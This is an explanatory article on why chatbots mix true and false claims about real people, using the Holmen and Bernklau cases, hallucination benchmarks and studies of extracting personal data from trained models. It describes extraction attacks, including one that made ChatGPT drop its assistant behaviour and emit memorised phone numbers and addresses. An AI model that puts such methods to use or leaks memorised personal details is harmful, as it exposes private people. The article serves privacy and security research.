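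A person's name may be common in the training text while the fact in question is absent, which fits the results of Cheang and colleagues. Familiarity with a name is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a model can answer a particular question about that person. This also suggests that people who are only moderately well known are most at risk of an invented answer. The model is likely to refuse for a complete stranger and to have the facts for a celebrity, but someone in between may be familiar enough for the model to answer and too poorly documented for the answer to be accurate. For instance, a newspaper reporter's name can appear above hundreds of articles that contain nothing about the reporter's own life.

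We can learn little about that middle group from the experiments, because Ferrando and colleagues discarded every subject that was neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, including those about whom the model got exactly one fact right. A person about whom a chatbot mixes true and false claims could easily be one of these. The theory also fits Bernklau, who published for decades, better than Holmen, who had no public profile. ChatGPT's default refusal may have been weaker at the time, or the model may have processed something in Holmen's name as familiar, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine the model to find out.

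### How a crime can attach to the reporter who covered it

Once a model starts writing a biography, it has to fill in the details. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, compares this process to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks in a story. The model completes a sentence of the form "[person] is a [nationality] [profession] known for [something]" with words that tend to occur together in its training text. The comparison is an illustration rather than an experimental result.

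The words near a court reporter's name describe other people's crimes. An article might have the reporter's name at the top, followed by a defendant's age, charge and sentence. In pre-training, the model predicts each of these words from text that includes the name, so after hundreds of such articles the name makes words like "abuse", "convicted" and "prison" more probable. If few pages say "he is a journalist", there may be little to correct this when a user asks who the person is. The model then completes "known for" with a crime the reporter covered, as happened to Bernklau.

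This kind of error is different from a wrong birthday. The singleton bound covers facts that the training text never settled, whereas a name above an article shows quite clearly who wrote it. Kalai and colleagues separately classify errors that arise because a model is poorly suited to the task. Their example is an old type of language model that predicted each word from the previous two. Whether the sentence is "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model bases its next word only on "out of". It therefore gives "her" and "his" the same probabilities in both cases, and it will be wrong at least half of the time, however much text it trains on.

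Modern models take in far more than two words, and when given an article about a crime, they can usually tell its author from the defendant. They have more difficulty when they no longer have the article and must rely on what training left in their weights. There, the association between a name and a crime may be stronger than the information about who did what. Obama's wrong birthplace in Cheang and colleagues' experiments was an error of this type.

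But association can't be the whole explanation, because chatbots don't describe every crime reporter as a criminal or every oncologist as a cancer patient. Many pages state a well-known reporter's job, and those statements probably outweigh the association. The error is therefore probably most common for people whose names appear often but whose roles are seldom stated. Researchers could test this by comparing reporters whose biographies have been published with reporters who have only bylines. Copilot was also able to search the web, so it may have misread Bernklau's articles while answering instead of relying on associations in its weights.

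Holmen had no connection to a real crime that the model could have wrongly attributed to him. It may have invented one because of how its answer began. The answer introduced him as someone who had "gained attention", and private people seldom gain national attention for something pleasant. News reports of family tragedies often name people who were previously unknown and give their town and the ages of their children. Once an answer has begun like such a report, a death and a trial become likely continuations. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the invented part was so serious.

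### How often are models wrong about people?

OpenAI has published more figures on this than most developers. Its PersonQA test checks models' answers to questions about people against publicly available facts, and the models can't browse the web. A report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada collects some of the results. Accuracy ranged from 15.5% for GPT-oss-20b, a small open model, to 70% for GPT-4.5, and averaged 41% across the models listed.

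A model can decline to answer, so an accuracy of 41% does not mean that the other 59% of its answers were inventions. eWeek reported separate PersonQA figures from OpenAI in 2025, with accuracy between 17% and 70% and hallucination rates between 13% and 52%. At least 31% of the least accurate model's answers were neither right nor hallucinated, because its hallucination rate was at most 52%.

Newer models have not always done better. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reports that o1, an earlier model designed to reason before answering, hallucinated on 16% of PersonQA questions. Its successor o3 hallucinated on 33%, and the smaller o4-mini on 48%.

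GPT-5, released in August 2025, brought a large improvement. OpenAI tested GPT-5-Thinking on FActScore, which checks generated biographies of notable people claim by claim. The reported hallucination rate was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. At 3.7%, a biography with 30 claims would average about one error. These figures aren't comparable with the PersonQA scores, because a model writing a biography can choose which facts to include, while PersonQA questions require particular ones.

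OpenAI also measured errors in ordinary ChatGPT conversations with browsing switched on. It found at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of GPT-5-Thinking's responses, compared with 22.0% of o3's. Those conversations covered every kind of subject, so the figures don't measure how often the models make false claims about people.

The trend continued in 2026. *GPT-5.6* (2026) is OpenAI's system card, a developer's report of test results, for the models that ChatGPT began using in August. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each of three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy questions, conversations in which users had reported errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI chose the prompts because models were likely to fail on them, and warns that the error rates do not represent normal use. It did not test questions about people separately.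 OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.

Models have become more accurate about famous people, but the improvement may not carry over to private ones. A biography test needs subjects whose lives are documented well enough for someone to check the answers. Models have also learned the most about these people, and web searches find the most about them. A search for the runner in the small town might return only her race results, or information about another woman with the same name.

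None of these tests counts answers that mix true and false claims. PersonQA scores each question separately, so it would not show whether a right answer about someone's town and a wrong one about a criminal record had appeared together. A biography score comes closer, since a biography with an error rate of 3.7% is mostly true. But it gives every error the same weight, so a model could improve its score while making just as many false accusations. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that a single answer can mix accurate information with hallucinations, but gives no figure for how often this happens. OpenAI told the investigators that it had never assessed the general accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's answers to questions about individuals.

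## How much personal data can be extracted from trained models?

Extraction means getting a model to output training data that it has memorised. Researchers trying to extract contact details report success rates from less than one in a thousand to more than nine in ten. The lowest rate came from prompts with little more than a person's name, and the highest from giving a small model that had trained on five copies of an email the text of that email up to where a phone number began. The rates vary this much because researchers differ in how they define extraction, how they train the model and how much of the original text they give it.

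### Four measures of memorisation

Suppose a model trains on a running club's web page that contains the sentence "To enter the spring race, call Anna Berg on 555-0142."

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, defined k-eidetic memorisation to single out rare text that a model has nevertheless memorised. ("Eidetic" usually describes a photographic memory.) A string s is k-eidetically memorised if some prompt makes s the model's most likely continuation, and at most k documents in the training data X contain s:

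|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

If Anna Berg's number appears on one page and some prompt makes the model output it, the memorisation is 1-eidetic, even if the page repeats the number ten times. If three pages contain the number, k must be at least 3. A low k is usually more worrying, because a number on a single page is more likely to be private than one on thousands of pages. But the definition allows almost any short prompt, so it doesn't show how likely an ordinary user is to come across the number.

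Verbatim completion tests a model with a fixed prompt. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) split a passage from the training data into a prefix of k tokens and the text that follows. That text is "extractable with k tokens of context" if the model, given the prefix, reproduces it exactly by choosing the most likely token at every step. (Here k counts tokens in the prompt, not documents.) In the example, a researcher types "To enter the spring race, call Anna Berg on" and checks whether the model continues with "555-0142". The test takes little compute and is easy to score, but only someone who already has the original text can run it.

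Associative memorisation is closer to what happens when a stranger asks about somebody. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) says that a model can associate a detail with its owner if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt, usually containing the owner's name, that makes the model output the detail. "What is Anna Berg's phone number?" is such a prompt. A model that completes the club's sentence correctly may still get this question wrong, because it may have learned which digits follow those words without linking them to her.

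These tests usually check one answer, in which the model always takes the likeliest next token, but a chatbot's answers vary. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculate the chance of success over many attempts. If one answer contains the detail with probability q, then n independent answers all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one contains it is

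1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the chance that it appears at least once in n answers is at least p. If each answer has a 1% chance of containing the passage, the chance that 100 answers all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it appears at least once about 63% of the time.

| Chance per answer | At least once in 10 answers | In 100 answers | In 1,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
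| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The hundred answers can go to different people. If a hundred neighbours each ask about Anna Berg once, in separate conversations, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them sees the detail. Repeating the question within one conversation can change that chance, because the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues.

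Tests that always take a model's most likely next token can miss memorised text. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B, an open model, correctly reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token passage. The correct next token was only the second most likely, so the model chose a different one and never returned to the original. When the researchers let it choose among the 40 most likely tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage.

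### What the early experiments recovered

Before 2020 many researchers assumed that large models memorised little, because the models trained on huge collections of text and predicted new text almost as well as their training text. Carlini and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They generated many texts with it, used statistical scores to choose 1,800 that looked memorised, and checked these against the training data with OpenAI's help.

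The researchers confirmed that 604 of the 1,800 outputs were memorised. Of these, 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact information, half of it belonging to private individuals. One output gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. Another contained the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in just one training document. The researchers weren't looking for anyone in particular, so the experiment doesn't show that someone could obtain a chosen person's details.

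Some of GPT-2's outputs also mixed true details with false claims, as chatbots later would. The model wrote a news article about the real murder of a woman in 2013 but named one of the victims of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. Another output began with a pornography producer's memorised Instagram biography, then falsely described an American fashion model as a pornography actress. Carlini and colleagues point out that such combinations are not k-eidetic memorisation, because no training document contains both pieces of information. A count of memorised text would therefore leave out the false connection, which is the most harmful part.

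Huang and colleagues tested whether someone could extract a particular person's details from a model. They used GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training data included emails written by employees of Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public after its accounting scandal. They collected 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses, leaving out Enron's own addresses, which follow an obvious pattern. The table gives the results for the largest model they tested, which has 2.7 billion parameters (weights).

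| What the model received | Correct addresses out of 3,238 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The name, in any of three short prompts | 0 or 1 | 0.03% at most |
| The name, in text laid out like an email header | 40 | 1.24% |
| The 50 tokens before the address | 177 | 5.47% |
| The 200 tokens before the address | 285 | 8.80% |

The model had therefore memorised far more addresses than it could connect with their owners. Even the 1.24% probably overstates this ability, because Huang and colleagues designed the header prompt after seeing how addresses appeared in the training data. They concluded that the models were "relatively safe", but warned that larger ones might not be. In *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), which also used a collection of emails, a model with 20 billion parameters correctly predicted about 3% of email addresses and 1% of phone numbers.

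The results were worse for models that had trained on sensitive records. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of texts) using cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They then simulated three attackers with different amounts of information. The first had none and collected any personal details that appeared when the model wrote freely. The second had a sentence with a gap, such as "John Doe lives in [blank], England", and the third also had a list of candidates for the gap.

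When the 774-million-parameter version generated text freely, it reproduced 23% of the PII in the court cases, but only 30% of the details it produced were in those cases. The same model filled in a missing name correctly 18% of the time, and 70% of the time when it chose from 100 candidates. Lukas and colleagues had excluded details that the model could already produce before fine-tuning.

None of these models was a chatbot, but *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) tested one, the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. At first it appeared to reveal almost no training data, as only 0.02% of the tokens it produced were in passages of 50 or more tokens that matched text in a nine-terabyte collection from the web. The researchers then found a way to make it stop behaving like an assistant and produce ordinary web text.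 For $200 in fees, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages of training data.

They examined 15,000 of these outputs and found that 16.9% contained memorised personally identifiable information (PII), including phone numbers, postal addresses and birthdays. Of the outputs that seemed to contain PII, 85.8% contained real PII. The method didn't work on the other commercial models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing the method. The 16.9% comes from a deliberate attack, so it isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users saw private information.

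A chatbot can memorise much more than a standard test detects. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, gave it the beginning of each and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens. ChatGPT produced them exactly in only 3.5% of cases, although it had already reproduced all 1,000 passages.

### Fine-tuning on private records

A hospital might fine-tune a model on patient records to sort reports or suggest follow-up care. The patients' names appear in the records but not in the answers the model is supposed to learn. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models memorise such names anyway. They used 26,306 discharge summaries and 2,553 pathology reports from a German university hospital, along with about 30,000 synthetic financial documents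 in seven languages.

After fine-tuning on the discharge summaries, a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama gave the real names in them a much higher probability than before, but this seldom made it output the right name. Given the 50 tokens before each name, it completed one name correctly before fine-tuning and about one afterwards. When the researchers also supplied the name's first letter, the number of correct completions rose from 25 to an average of 46 over five training runs. The number of different names hardly changed, from 15 to an average of 14, so the extra correct completions were mostly repeats of the same names.

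In the financial documents, the model completed 10.0% of the details correctly before fine-tuning and 11.3% afterwards. Most of the correct answers didn't depend on fine-tuning, which suggests that measured leakage includes many details that a model can infer from cues or commonly used names. Szep and colleagues also found that other wordings of the request extracted more names than the original text alone, and they treat their main results as a lower bound.

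*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) reports a far higher success rate for extracting phone numbers. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 14,500 Enron emails plus 2,000 emails containing phone numbers, each included between one and five times. They then gave each model the part of the email before the number and counted only exact matches.

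| Copies of the email in the fine-tuning data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers recovered from Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Numbers recovered from Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Rates can be lower for other models trained on emails. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used Enron emails and a model of about the same size, with 1.1 billion parameters. They applied the repeated-answer measure to 3,000 prompts for email addresses and 3,000 for phone numbers, each consisting of the 100 tokens before the detail. With 10,000 attempts per prompt, 213 email addresses and 5 phone numbers had at least an even chance of appearing. The model had trained on the emails only once, at the low learning rate used at the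 end of its pre-training. This gentler training may explain much of the gap, although the two teams also chose their emails differently.

How much personal data can be extracted also depends on the model's design. Luo and colleagues compared their standard model with a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in varying order instead of writing from left to right. In a diffusion model of the same size and with the same training, at most 16 email addresses and no phone numbers had at least an even chance of being extracted. In a much larger one, with 8 billion parameters, 179 email addresses and 23 phone numbers did. It revealed the most when it filled in one token at a time, as standard models do.

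Fine-tuning is a particular concern for organisations that adapt models to their own files. It is less likely to explain what ChatGPT wrote about Holmen or what Copilot wrote about Bernklau, because no public account of either case suggests that the developers had trained on private records about the men. A general chatbot's memorised details come mainly from the web text used in pre-training.

### What makes memorisation more likely

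Repetition increases the risk in most experiments. In a single document in GPT-2's training data, some web links occurred hundreds of times and others only a few. The largest version of GPT-2 could reproduce every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest could reproduce none without extra help. Carlini and colleagues later tested GPT-Neo on passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times, and found that the share it could complete rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of copies. Lukas and colleagues found that PII that occurred twice as often in their fine-tuning data leaked about twice as often.

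Szep and colleagues seem to contradict this. A name's frequency in the discharge summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made it learn much faster. The results probably differ because Szep and colleagues counted the same name across different records, whereas Al Sahili and colleagues repeated entire emails. A surname shared by forty patients appears in forty different contexts, and its frequency need not make any of them easier for the model to complete. Memorisation seems to depend on repeating the name together with the same surrounding text.

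Larger models memorise more. In the GPT-Neo experiments, a tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages that a model could complete. To check that larger models weren't just better at predicting text, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6%, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. For passages that occurred only once in the training data, Al Sahili and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 20% for a model with 125 million parameters to 71% for one with 6 billion. They took these passages from a public competition whose organisers had chosen ones that were relatively easy to complete.

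Larger models are also better at guessing. Before any training on the hospital's discharge summaries, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 that Szep and colleagues tested completed 4 names correctly and the largest completed 51. The summaries are private, so the models can't have got these names by memorising them. This makes it hard to tell how much of a larger model's success with personal details is due to memorisation and how much to better use of clues.

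Models usually reproduce more memorised text when the prompt is longer. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of the original text, and 65% when given 450. Repeated text was overrepresented in the sample, so these figures show the effect of prompt length, not how much of the training data the model had memorised overall. Szep and colleagues also found that extraction rose sharply between 25 and 50 tokens, but in most tests it increased little beyond that.

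A prompt's wording can matter as much as its length. GPT-2 recited 25 correct digits of pi when given just the first few, and 799 when a couple of extra words identified the number as pi. Carlini and colleagues found 273 memorised passages by prompting GPT-2 with snippets of web text. They couldn't reliably reproduce any of them with the same snippets, but they recovered nearly all by supplying the whole text leading up to each passage. Memorised details can therefore be absent from many conversations and then appear in one that happens to resemble the original page.

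The language of the text also has some effect, though researchers don't agree on which languages are most exposed. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on a mix of synthetic documents in seven languages and repeated this three times. They extracted the most personal data from the English and Spanish documents and the least from the German, Italian and Swedish ones, with Dutch and French in between. The differences were usually 2 to 4 percentage points.

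Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, found a different order among languages using 10,000 medical sentences. After five-word prompts, they recovered more than 8,000 distinct pieces of training text in Italian and more than 6,000 in Spanish, but only about 1,200 in French and fewer than 1,000 in English. They attribute this to features of the languages, such as how predictable each word is from its neighbours, but they started from a different pre-trained model for each language, so the models may account for some of the difference. They also measured medical text in general, not personal details.

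English was the most vulnerable language in another of their tests, membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular text was in the training data. The attacker was right 59% of the time for English and 50% for French, which is no better than chance. The ranking of languages therefore depends on the measure, even within one experiment. Neither team tested Norwegian, the language of most local reporting that might have mentioned Holmen. Luo and colleagues describe earlier work in which, among similar languages, those with less training text tended to show more memorisation. However, Swedish, which is closely related to Norwegian, had the lowest rate of the seven languages in Szep and colleagues' experiment.

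### Telling a memorised detail from an invented one

Someone who extracts a phone number still has to find out whether it is real. Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether membership inference could help. They gave a model the first half of a training passage, generated 20 possible endings and used various scores to choose the one most likely to be genuine. The best methods chose an ending that exactly matched the original text about 51% of the time. Most of the more elaborate scores did no better than choosing the ending the model gave the highest probability.

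The probability was more informative when the researchers used it to accept or reject an answer. For phone numbers, it separated correct answers from incorrect ones with a score of about 0.91 in both fine-tuned models (0.5 is chance). A model tends to assign a high probability to a number it has memorised, but spreads the probability over many possible digits when it invents one.

People reading a chatbot's answer usually don't see these probabilities. Hayes and colleagues argue that one success in several attempts is enough for an attacker, pointing out that a reader can check a phone number by calling it. There is no equally quick way to check a claim that a man has a criminal record.

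### What a name alone brings out

People who ask a chatbot about someone usually type a name and perhaps a town. They don't have 50 tokens of an old email or web page, and if they did, they could often find the personal detail in the rest of the text. High rates of verbatim completion therefore show what a model has stored, but overstate what an ordinary question is likely to extract. Associative memorisation is the most relevant measure for mixed answers, and it was low in the experiments with email addresses and phone numbers.

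These association experiments are from 2022 and 2023 and used models that were tiny by current standards. If association improves with size, as Huang and colleagues expected, today's chatbots could do considerably better. The closest evidence for newer models is OpenAI's PersonQA test, but its questions are about publicly available facts, so the results show little about how well a model connects a private person's name with a detail that appears on one or two pages.

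Contact details are also an unusually strict test, because one wrong digit makes a phone number wrong and nothing about a person's name helps to predict it. The name of Holmen's home town is one common word, and the number of sons he has is small. Such details should be easier for a model to associate with a name than an email address is, though they are also easier to guess. A test that looks for 50 matching tokens would miss them.

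To adapt the repeated-answer measure to mixed answers, researchers would need to know how often the true detail and the false claim appear together. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers about Anna Berg give her correct home town and 1% accuse her of a crime. If the two are independent, 0.1% of answers contain both, and the chance of at least one mixed answer in 100 is 9.5%. If the accusation appears only in long biographies that always include her correct home town, 1% of answers contain both, and the chance is 63%. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers would have to ask about the same people many times and record both parts of each answer. The extraction experiments recorded only whether the model reproduced its training data.

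## Were the true details remembered, looked up or guessed?

A chatbot that gets someone's home town right may have memorised it in training, found it on a web page while answering, or guessed it. The reader sees the same correct answer in each case. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that nobody can tell memorisation, inference and guessing apart from the output alone. An investigator has to ask again under different conditions to separate them.

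### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Ask many times | Switch off browsing | Ask about invented people with similar names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | The detail keeps coming back, even with different wording. | It still appears. | It appears much less often. |
| Retrieval | It comes back as long as the search finds the same pages. | It disappears. | It appears much less often, because no page describes them. |
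| Chance | It varies, unless the model has a favourite guess. | Nothing changes. | It appears about as often. |

A detail can also come from earlier in the conversation. To rule this out, the investigator has to start a new conversation each time, with any saved information about the user switched off.

Repetition alone is weak evidence that a model remembered a detail, because models can also repeat the same guess. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested eight models on 100 public figures and 100 invented people. The answers usually converged on a single value much more clearly for the public figures than for the invented people. But many models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" when asked which hand someone used, and "+1" when asked for a phone number.

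The invented names also need to carry the same clues as the real one. Staufer and Morehouse combined first names and surnames from different origins, which removes many of those clues. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) kept them by shuffling the names of voters in North Carolina and Florida within each racial category and leaving each record's county unchanged. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash identified the racial category of these invented voters at least as accurately as that of real ones, in samples of 2,000 per state. The model therefore didn't need to remember the real voters to classify them, although some of the invented names may belong to people elsewhere.

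Chance matches can be common even for details that look unique. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that generate artificial records, which a hospital might share in place of its patients' real ones. The researchers divided real records at random into two groups, gave the system only one group, and checked its output against both. They call a match a "phantom disclosure" if it would have been just as likely without the person's record. In a finance dataset, 271 of 763 matches with personal details were phantoms. Some phantoms may still involve memory, because the model's original training data can include web pages about the same person.

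### When the prompt gives the answer away

Suppose Anna Berg's email address consists of her two names run together, at Gmail. A model could produce it correctly without ever having encountered it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that earlier studies counted many such guesses as memorisation. They propose a score for how much of the answer the prompt already contains:

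c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

Here s is the personal detail, p is the prompt, and |s| is the number of characters in the detail. LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that s and p share, ignoring capitalization, spaces and punctuation. For email addresses, the researchers score the parts before and after the @ separately, leave out endings such as ".com", and take an average of the two scores weighted by length.

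The prompt "The email of Anna Berg is" contains all eight letters of "annaberg" and four of the five letters of "gmail", because "email" includes "mail". The score is (8 + 4)/13, or 0.92. Her phone number would score zero with a similar prompt, because the prompt would contain no digits.

Luo and colleagues then count successes only among prompts that score below a chosen threshold, τ:

HR(τ) = the share of details with c(s, p) < τ that the model reproduces exactly

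They regard success at low scores as a necessary condition for claiming that a model has memorised something.

They applied this to three versions of the multilingual model mGPT, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. The models were trained on mC4, a public collection of web text, so the researchers could check what was in the training data. They extracted nearly 49,000 sets of a name, an email address and a phone number, in 32 languages. The table shows the results for the largest model.

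| Test | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct after the 100 tokens before the detail | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| Average cue score of those it got right | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average cue score of those it got wrong | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Correct after a name, with or without the other contact detail, in six wordings | 172 (0.06%) | 12 (under 0.01%) |

The model rarely succeeded, and most of its successes depended on cues. For prompts that scored below 0.5, the success rate for email addresses was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only one or two digits. French pages, which had many such near-duplicates, accounted for 59 of the 118 correct phone numbers.

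None of the three models gave a correct phone number from a name alone. The few correct numbers came from prompts that also included the person's email address, which contained the digits. About five in six of the email addresses that the largest model got from names were at Gmail, and they closely resembled their owners' names.

The researchers also tested the model on 16,826 examples from outside its training data. It couldn't have memorized these, but at similar cue scores it reproduced them about as often as the examples it had trained on.

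A few completions still passed the test. The largest model correctly completed a Belarusian email address with a cue score of zero and an English phone number with a score of 0.20. The test may miss some real memorisation, because a model can memorise an address that resembles its owner's name. The similar results for new examples suggest that this was uncommon.

Luo and colleagues got similar results when they repeated earlier work with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Enron emails. Given only names, it produced 28 correct email addresses, or 0.21%, and half of them were at general providers such as Hotmail. They also tried eight membership inference methods on the mGPT models. The methods scored between 0.5 and 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

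### Evidence for more memorisation

No one seems to have replied directly to this study, but several other results show more leakage. Al Sahili and colleagues recovered up to 94% of phone numbers from a model they had fine-tuned on repeated emails. Luo and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. Nasr and colleagues extracted real contact details from ChatGPT without naming anyone, but when Luo and colleagues asked their largest model to list personal contact details, only about 0.3% of its answers were real. Luo and colleagues used base models of modest size, so the low rates may not apply to a commercial chatbot.

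Models clearly remember facts about famous people. Staufer and colleagues point out that a random guess at a full date of birth has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right, yet several models often gave public figures' birth dates correctly.

The results for ordinary people are much harder to attribute to memory. Staufer and colleagues asked 303 EU residents to choose personal details and check what GPT-4o produced for their names. GPT-4o gave the right number of children for 10 of 21 people, the right birthplace for 15 of 39 and the right residence for 7 of 24. Only 2 of the 21 said that their number of children was available online, so at least eight of the ten correct answers probably did not come from a web page about the person.

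The test also made guessing easier. Some of its prompts began the answer with random characters, but others gave the first two characters of the true answer. The number of children a person has is usually a single digit, so a prompt with the true characters may have contained the whole answer. Names also made guessing easier. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported that 50.3% of the answers were correct, compared with 28.4% for the others.

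### The search for Holmen's source

Retrieval is the least likely explanation for the true details in the answer about Holmen. According to noyb, ChatGPT began searching the web for answers about people only after he asked his question.

The Decoder article *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting Holmen's name to a murder. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT confused him with a namesake. The search doesn't show whether some other page, such as a club's member list, linked him to Trondheim.

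The Decoder also tried to reproduce the false claims with ChatGPT, Mistral, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, but none of the chatbots repeated them. ChatGPT had changed by then, and the other companies' models had their own training data, so these attempts are weak evidence about the model Holmen used.

noyb told The Decoder that ChatGPT's memory function, which carries personal information over from earlier chats, was off. But Holmen had asked about his brother and other matters in the same conversation, and noyb has published only a screenshot of the answer about the murders. He may have mentioned Trondheim or his sons himself. He may also have mentioned something that allowed the model to work out the town. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this kind of inference in an earlier model. Without browsing, it could link an email address at Rutgers University with a New Jersey phone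 number by reasoning from the university's location.

Noyb says the false answer could also be reproduced from other users' accounts, but it has not shared evidence of this. If the answers from those accounts included Trondheim and three sons, Holmen's earlier messages could not be the source of those details.

### How likely is a lucky guess?

Official statistics give a rough idea of how often "Trondheim and three sons" would fit a Norwegian father chosen at random. Statistics Norway's *number of children distributed by age and cohort* covers men born in 1975, the most recent group with figures for age 45. At that age, 25.4% had no children and 18.1% had three, so about 24.3% of the fathers had three. If each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, one in eight of those fathers has three sons, or about 3.0% of all fathers.

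Statistics Norway counted 202,397 people in the Trondheim urban area at the start of 2026, out of 5,617,894 in the country, or 3.6%. If family size doesn't depend on where people live, the chance that both details fit is

0.243 × 0.125 × 0.036 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. This treats a man's home town as the place where he lives now, which is not always true.

The probability that the model was guessing about Holmen depends on how likely it was to have memorised these facts in the first place, as well as on the 1 in 900 figure. Suppose someone believed, before reading the answer, that there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model had memorised both facts and would state them. Memory and chance would then be about equally likely explanations, even though the 1 in 900 figure looks like strong evidence of memory.

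The two details may also have different origins. A private person's town is more likely to be online than the number of his sons. In the study by Staufer and colleagues, 14 of the 24 people who checked their residence said it was available online. If the model remembered Trondheim and guessed the family, the chance of the family details matching by coincidence is about 1 in 33.

Holmen's name may also have made a correct guess more likely. The calculation already assumes that he is Norwegian, but a name can also suggest a person's age or region. If men with names like his were three times as common in Trondheim as in the rest of Norway, the chance of a match would be nearly three times as high. Staufer notes that models often group rarely mentioned people together, which limits their ability to recall unique details. A model might therefore give many little-known Norwegians similar biographies,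 and some of those would match the real person.

The cue score does not solve this problem, because it measures only shared spelling. The Norwegian name in the question "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" makes Trondheim a much better guess than a town in Brazil. But the question has no two consecutive letters in common with "Trondheim", so the town scores just 0.11, which indicates almost no hint in the prompt.

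The calculation also counts only the details that turned out to be right. If the answer had described a man from Oslo with a son and a daughter, it would have fitted about 1 in 21 Norwegian fathers by the same method. A long answer gives the model many chances to get something right. If it contains ten guessed details, each with a 10% chance of being correct, at least two will be correct 26% of the time, and the reader will naturally notice the correct ones. The sons in the answer are 7 and 10, and a three-year gap is common between brothers, although noyb's complaint calls the real sons' age gap "eerily similar".

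Finally, people seldom report answers that get everything wrong. If 10,000 Norwegian fathers received invented stories that placed them in Trondheim with three sons, about 11 would find both details correct, and they would have the most reason to complain. Nobody knows how many people have received such stories. Holmen also searched repeatedly, which gave the model more than one chance to match the details of his life.

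### What would settle it

OpenAI could search the training data for Holmen's name. If no document linked him to Trondheim or to three sons, the model would be very unlikely to have remembered those details. If one did, the model might have learned the detail from it, but could still have guessed. Outsiders can't do this search because AI companies don't usually reveal their training data, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* points out. Luo and colleagues could check their results only because mC4 is public.

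The full conversation would show whether Holmen had supplied the details himself. He and noyb can presumably read it, since noyb's complaint says the conversation still exists and gives a permanent link to it. The Norwegian data protection authority therefore received the link, which is blacked out in the public version. OpenAI's logs, if it kept them, could also show which version of the model answered and whether it used any tools.

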